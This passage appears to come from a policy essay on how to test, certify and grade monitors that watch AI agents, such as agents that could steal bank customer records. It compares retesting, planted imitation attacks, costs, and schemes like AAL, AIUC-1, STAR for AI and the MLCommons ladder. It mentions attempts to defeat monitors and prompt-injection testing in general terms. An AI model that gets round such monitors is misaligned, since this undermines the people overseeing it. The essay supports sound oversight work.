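The simplest remedy is an expiry date. Europe's Common Criteria certificates normally last up to five years, and AIUC-1 requires tests every quarter. Expiry dates are easy for buyers to understand, but a product can change before its result expires. If a bank changes its agent's model every three months but relies on a result for a year, it will spend nine of those twelve months using models the result doesn't describe.

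Retesting after each significant change puts the spending where there is more reason to expect a different result. But someone has to decide which changes are significant, and a vendor that pays for retests will prefer to call its changes minor. Attackers who adapt also won't trigger a retest, because they don't announce what they have changed.

Common Criteria has long had rules for patched products. Without them, a customer would have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version with no certificate. Under a procedure called assurance continuity, the vendor lists its changes and analyses their effect on security. If the certifying body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. After a major change, a laboratory evaluates the product again, but it can reuse earlier work. The European scheme also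 provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed.

A vendor's written analysis would be a poor way to decide which changes to an agent monitor are minor. Rewording one instruction to the model that judges actions might look trivial but alter thousands of decisions. It would be safer to run the old and new versions on the same few hundred cases and compare the results. The rules would also have to cover changes to the agent, because a new agent model can sharply lower a monitor's score even if the certified product hasn't changed.

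Testers already have some material for such retests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, along with code for the calculations. Anyone could rerun these tests when a new model appears. However, later models may be trained on public test cases, so these cases need replacing too.

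The bank could go further and measure detection continuously by planting ten imitation thefts in its agents' work every day, using invented customers and an outside address that it controls. If the monitor normally catches 95% of them, it will miss three or four of the 70 planted in a week. If its detection rate falls to 80%, it will miss about 14. If the bank investigates whenever there are nine or more misses in a week, it will detect this fall in the first full week about 95% of the time, and will investigate needlessly in fewer than one week in 100. A fall from 99% to 97% would take about a month to detect with reasonable confidence.

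Planted events test a monitor only on harms that somebody thought to plant, and they have to vary, or the monitor's developers may tune it to them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a broader approach for the company's own agents that combines recorded incidents and simulated attacks with audits of current traffic and attempts to defeat the monitors. Audits can find harms that nobody imagined, but they take a lot of labour. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who picks actions at random will read about 10,000 to find a harmful one.

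Outsiders could also do the continuous checking. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test specific claims about their monitors, such as the claim that they cover every internal use of agents. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal concerns developers' internal agents, but a group of banks could ask for similar access to a monitoring vendor. This would help with a problem a participant raised in the NIST workshops, that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

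### What fresher results cost

The right choice depends on costs. Suppose a full laboratory test of one monitor costs $60,000, a short retest costs $6,000, and planting events costs a bank $30,000 a year in staff time. The vendor updates its monitor every month and the bank changes its agent's model every quarter, for a total of 16 changes a year.

| | Cost per year | How long a large drop could go unnoticed |
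|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | $60,000 | Up to a year |
| Full test every quarter | $240,000 | Up to three months |
| Yearly full test and a short retest after every change | $156,000 | Days if an announced change caused it, up to a year if attackers adapted |
| Yearly full test and ten planted events a day | $90,000 | About a week, for the kinds of harm the bank plants |

For one bank acting alone, planted events keep results the most current for the money. If six banks shared the laboratory's fees, quarterly full tests would cost each of them $40,000, the same as a shared yearly test plus the bank's own planted events. Quarterly tests would then be better for banks that worry most about new kinds of attack, since the laboratory could write new cases each time. Planted events would suit a bank that often changes its models, tools or settings, because a laboratory would not see those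 changes.

Planted events also produce results that other buyers can't easily use, because each bank plants its own cases in its own traffic. Banks could agree on a common set of cases and pool their counts by vendor, version and agent model. If ten banks each planted ten events a day, they would have 3,000 results from real deployments in a month, enough to notice when a new version works well at nine banks and badly at the tenth.

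## Graded levels proposed for AI agents and what a grade can sum up

Someone choosing between six monitors would have to compare six sets of detection rates, false positive rates, test conditions and dates, even with pooled results from other banks. Most people would rather have a grade for each product. The seventh premise is that a grade can sum up such results without misleading. No scheme covered here grades agent monitors as products, but four offer levels or certificates for AI companies and agents, and a scheme for monitors would probably borrow from them.

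### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each level describes how confident the auditor can be in the audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000, feasible now |
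| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more, feasible by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the auditor's own monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year, perhaps feasible in early 2027 |
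| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year, perhaps feasible in late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues made these estimates in January 2026 and call the costs very uncertain. The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They intend AAL-4 for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

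An AAL, like a Common Criteria level, rates how rigorously safeguards were checked, not how good they are. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. But they expect most published findings to be favourable, because companies can usually fix problems before publication. If so, readers may come to treat a high AAL as a sign of good safeguards.

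An AAL audit could still produce useful evidence about a laboratory's own monitor. Even at AAL-1, the auditor can switch some safety filters on and off, and so could run the same attacks both ways to distinguish what the monitor caught from what the model refused. At AAL-2, the auditor also confirms that the audited models are the ones the company has deployed, which would make it harder for a company to submit a special version, as Qihoo did. But the framework sets no maximum miss rate, and the monitor would be a small part of a very large audit.

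Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because auditors who look only at a well-behaved flagship product can miss a riskier one elsewhere. A bank choosing a monitor needs to know about that one component, and it could learn very little about it from a sound verdict on all of the developer's safety practices.

### AIUC-1

The AIUC-1 standard has no levels, so a company's agent either gets the certificate or doesn't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the standard in 2025, and the July 2026 release has 51 requirements.

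AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that outside auditors with AIUC-1 accreditation examine the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate (*Response to Consultation*). Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says that the auditor looks at production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds a certificate.

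The AIUC-1 standard distinguishes between what a company should do and what it may do. A company should detect and log attempted prompt injections, review its detection rules every quarter, raise alerts when an agent tries to reach unauthorised systems, and track every tool call. Outside experts should test the agent's tool calls every quarter. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate, and a company may, but need not, measure how often its input filter wrongly blocks or passes something. Two of the requirements closest to a monitor's job are optional: watching for risks across categories and flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review.

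Under the standard, companies should also formally approve important changes, such as a 10% change in test performance. If an update reduced the share of attacks a monitor catches from 95% to 88%, the change would be less than 10%, even though the monitor would miss more than twice as many attacks.

Certified companies tend to announce the number of tests and the absence of serious failures. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests of an agent platform from the accounting firm KPMG found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The tests covered hallucinations, high-risk topics, unsafe content, prompt injection and other scenarios. If 150 of them were independent prompt injection attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 2%. The announcement doesn't give the number of minor failures or show whether a monitor or the model itself stopped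 the attacks.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since the vendor chooses what to certify. He also advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

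Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman, one of those auditors, adds that AIUC's team helps a company fix its gaps before testing it, so AIUC may be judging its own advice. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

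AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them an incentive to be accurate, because they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries. Suppose a certifier insures one in ten of the agents it certifies, for up to $1 million each. Careless testing saves it $10,000 per certificate but raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. The extra claims cost it $2,000 per certificate on average, so careless testing is more profitable. If it insured every agent it certified, the extra claims would cost $20,000 per certificate, and careful testing would be more profitable. In this example, the certifier has a financial incentive to test carefully only if it insures more than half of the agents it certifies.

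Even then, an insurer cares about the losses it covers. If a stolen customer table harms the bank's customers in ways the policy excludes, the insurer has no financial reason to test for that harm.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". It also says that a vendor's certificate doesn't show whether a bank has configured the product properly. The partnership with AICPA, which Bramwell reported in October 2026, brings in a body with its own reputation to protect. The partnership would reduce the conflict of interest more if AICPA also took over accrediting the auditors.

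### STAR for AI and the MLCommons ladder

The levels in STAR for AI, a scheme run by an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, mainly reflect who checked a company's controls. At Level 1, the company answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers. Level 2 requires an outside assessor. The controls behind the scheme, now in version 1.1, call for an independent assessment at least once a year. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell each provider to define its own requirements for testing, validation and performance monitoring, so two vendors could reach the same level with very different requirements.

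MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes almost the opposite approach and grades what an agent can do. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, describe a separate ladder for each task, such as booking flights:

| Level | What the agent has to show |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Research benchmarks suggest it may be able to do the task |
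| R1, capable | It can do the task in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3, confidential | It protects confidential information |
| R3, controlled | The user can direct and overrule it |
| R3, robust | It copes with unusual circumstances |
| R4, secure | It resists attack |
| R5, reliable | It is predictable, explains its actions and meets the remaining principles |

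MLCommons plans to build the expensive tests for a level only after some agent has reached the level below. This avoids unnecessary work, such as building security tests for flight-booking agents before any of them can book flights. MLCommons also plans to keep parts of the tests secret and refresh them with new data.

When McGregor and colleagues published the ladder in December 2025, no agent had definitively passed R0 on any of the four tasks they examined. An agent that ran a simulated vending machine business came closest. For three of the tasks, they looked at whether an agent could succeed four times in a row. This is demanding, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has only a 66% chance of succeeding four times in a row. They expected agents to improve soon, so these results describe how agents performed when the ladder was published, not what they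 can do now.

The ladder has no separate grade for a monitor, so a bank couldn't tell whether an agent reached R4 because of its monitor or its model's own refusals.

### Four meanings of "level 2"

The schemes' levels look as though a buyer could convert one into another, but the same number means something different in each:

| Label | What it means |
|---|---|
| EAL2 | A laboratory examined a product's basic design and repeated some of its developer's tests |
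| AAL-2 | Auditors spent months examining a frontier developer and some of its systems |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An outside assessor examined a company's controls |
| R2 | An agent can do a particular task and stays within its limits |

A buyer could convert levels between two schemes only if both graded the same property of the same thing. An AAL-2 audit of a developer doesn't settle whether its flight-booking agent would reach R2. A higher level on one scale need not mean a higher level on the other, since a more thorough audit may show that an agent exceeds its limits more often than anyone thought.

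The abbreviation "AAL" is also ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues found out late that it already stood for "Authenticator Assurance Level", and that someone else had used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning.

The underlying evidence is easier to reuse. If one auditor has confirmed that only three people can change a monitor's settings, a second auditor has little reason to start from nothing. Many schemes publish tables, often called crosswalks, that match their requirements to those of other schemes, but a match may mean only that both schemes cover the same topic. AIUC's table for the Financial Stability Board lists five kinds of evidence under human oversight, and AIUC describes four of them elsewhere in the submission as optional or supplemental. A company could therefore hold the certificate and appear to satisfy that line of the table without having any of the four.

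### When one grade has to cover two facts

Suppose Alder's and Birch's monitors both flag 0.5% of legitimate actions. Skilled outsiders attacked Alder's monitor for a month, changing their methods as they learned, and it stopped 1,600 of 2,000 attacks, or 80%. A laboratory ran a simple script against Birch's for a day, and it stopped 19 of 20 attacks, or 95%. Birch's monitor has the better result, but Alder's was tested much more thoroughly. A single grade must rank one above the other or rate them equal, and either way the reader loses important information.

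A tester could average thoroughness and protection into one score. Suppose it gives Alder 90 points out of 100 for thoroughness and Birch 30, and uses their detection rates as points for protection. With equal weights, Alder wins by 85 to 62.5. If protection counts for 90% of the total, Birch wins by 88.5 to 81. They tie when protection counts for exactly 80%. No measurement can determine the right weight. The points for thoroughness are also arbitrary, because although a month of skilled attacks is a better test than a day of scripted ones, there is no good reason to call it three times as good.

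Another option is to require both a minimum standard of testing and a minimum detection rate at every level. Level 3 might require a month of skilled attacks and a detection rate of at least 90%. Alder's product would then miss Level 3 because it lets through too many attacks, and Birch's would miss it because nobody has tested it hard enough. A buyer who saw two products at Level 2 would think they were similar.

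The most promising option is to treat a light test as a source of uncertainty and publish only the rate that the evidence supports. With 95% confidence, Alder's monitor stops at least 78% of attacks like those in its test. Birch's monitor has the same lower limit, based on only 20 attacks. This method treats small samples fairly and discourages vendors from advertising a lucky score. But it gives both products the same number, although Birch's true rate could easily be far higher. It also can't account for the difference between a test run by a script and one run by a skilled attacker.

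If the bank needs a monitor that stops 90% of attacks, it can rule out Alder's, because the test with 2,000 attacks has already shown that it isn't good enough. Birch's might be good enough, so the bank should pay for a better test of it. If Birch's monitor then stopped 285 of 300 skilled attacks, the bank could be confident that it stops at least about 92% of them. If the bank saw only the same grade for both monitors, it would have no reason to pay for testing one rather than the other.

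### A profile with separate entries

The alternative is to publish the facts side by side. Here is such a profile for Alder, Birch and a third vendor, Cedar:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness of checking | A month of skilled, adaptive attacks | One day of scripted attacks | One day of scripted attacks |
| Attacks stopped | 80% of 2,000 | 95% of 20 | 50% of 20 |
| Legitimate actions flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
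| Scope | Theft of customer records by email agents | Same | Same |
| Date and version | October 2026, version 4.1 | November 2026, version 2.0 | November 2026, version 7.3 |

One product ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every entry that matters and better on at least one. Alder and Birch both rank above Cedar, but neither ranks above the other, which is appropriate until someone tests Birch's monitor properly.

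Too many entries would leave almost all products unranked against each other. If products' positions on each entry were independent and there were no ties, one product would beat the other on every entry in half of all pairs if there were two entries, but in only an eighth if there were four. A shortlist of six products has 15 pairs, so a buyer could rank about seven or eight pairs using two entries and about two pairs using four. Buyers could probably rank more pairs of real products, because a careful vendor is likely to do well on several entries.

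Scope and date therefore make sense as filters. The bank would first remove any monitor that doesn't cover the harms the bank worries about, or whose result is for an old version. Then it would compare the rest on thoroughness, attacks stopped and false positives. That could still leave some pairs unranked, but the bank would know which facts it had to weigh.

Parts of existing schemes already work this way. The three R3 grades in the MLCommons ladder are separate, and McGregor and colleagues give the example of an imaginary car sales agent that is capable, bounded and controlled but has mixed results for confidentiality and robustness. A dealer who doesn't mind the agent revealing the lowest acceptable price could try it, while another could wait. AIUC suggests that a bank keep an assurance record for each important agent, listing the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date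 and scope of testing, open findings, and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. Adding measured error rates would make this record a good profile for a monitor.

### The demand for one number

One objection to reporting five separate entries is that buyers want one number, and vendors' marketing departments will produce a simple ranking if testers don't. A purchasing manager with 40 suppliers to approve may not read five entries for each. When MITRE published detailed results without an overall score, vendors promoted the measures on which they came first.

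I think the objection is right about how people behave, but it doesn't justify a universal grade. The bank can calculate its own number from a profile, such as the expected yearly cost of misses and false alarms at its volume of traffic. Another bank may calculate a different number from the same profile. This avoids the problem with Zypero's customisable scores, because the published entries stay the same for everyone and only the final calculation differs.

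For buyers who won't do the calculation, a tester could add a plain verdict for a particular use, such as "meets the requirements for email agents", as long as it appears next to the entries. Like a Common Criteria certificate, a pass would help buyers shortlist products but not choose among them.

A single ranking also does no harm when one product is better on every entry, because any sensible weights would give the same order. A tester could rank those pairs and mark the rest as unranked. Some buyers will find an incomplete ranking annoying, and they will look mostly at whichever entry is printed largest. That entry should be the share of attacks stopped, with its lower limit, rather than the grade for thoroughness.

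### What could make vendors accept grading

A vendor with a weak monitor has little reason to volunteer for a test, and a vendor with a good one may not want to pay for it. Buyers can change this by thinking less of vendors that publish no result. Suppose four vendors' monitors stop 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks, and buyers assume that each unpublished monitor performs at the average for the unpublished group. If no vendor publishes, buyers assume 75%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. The average for the other two is then 65%, so the vendor at 70% also gains by publishing, which leaves only the worst vendor without a published result. The argument fails if tests cost more than the extra sales are worth, or if buyers accept an unsupported "99%" in place of a test result.

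Purchasing rules are the most direct way to apply this pressure. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 certification is that buyers ask for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits in public procurement, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defence. Vendors will look for the easiest certificate if buyers ask only whether they have one. To get vendors to run more informative tests, buyers can ask for the miss rate, the false positive rate, the tested configuration and the date.

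Insurers could charge lower premiums to customers whose monitors do well in tests. Suppose a bank expects 100 attempted thefts a year, each costing $10,000 if it succeeds. With a monitor that stops 80% of them, the expected loss is $200,000, and with one that stops 95% it is $50,000. An insurer that trusted the test results could charge up to $150,000 less for the better monitor. An insurer that couldn't tell the two apart would have to charge the same premium for both. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI losses, and then the bank would get no discount for a better monitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly which exclusions insurers may use, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI coverage.

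Legislation has so far concentrated on AI developers. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind. The law doesn't apply to companies that only sell monitors, but it may help indirectly, since auditors will need people who can test AI safeguards, and some of those people could later test monitors.

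Financial regulation could affect a bank's purchases sooner. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to recommend that, for high-risk uses of AI, people independent of the developers review both performance tests and evidence that controls work in the bank's own setting. AIUC admits it would profit from such a rule, though its proposal would let banks use their own independent staff for the reviews. The board's recommendations aren't directly binding, but if national regulators adopted this one, a bank would have to ask its vendors for evidence about its monitor that neither a detection rate alone nor a certificate provides.
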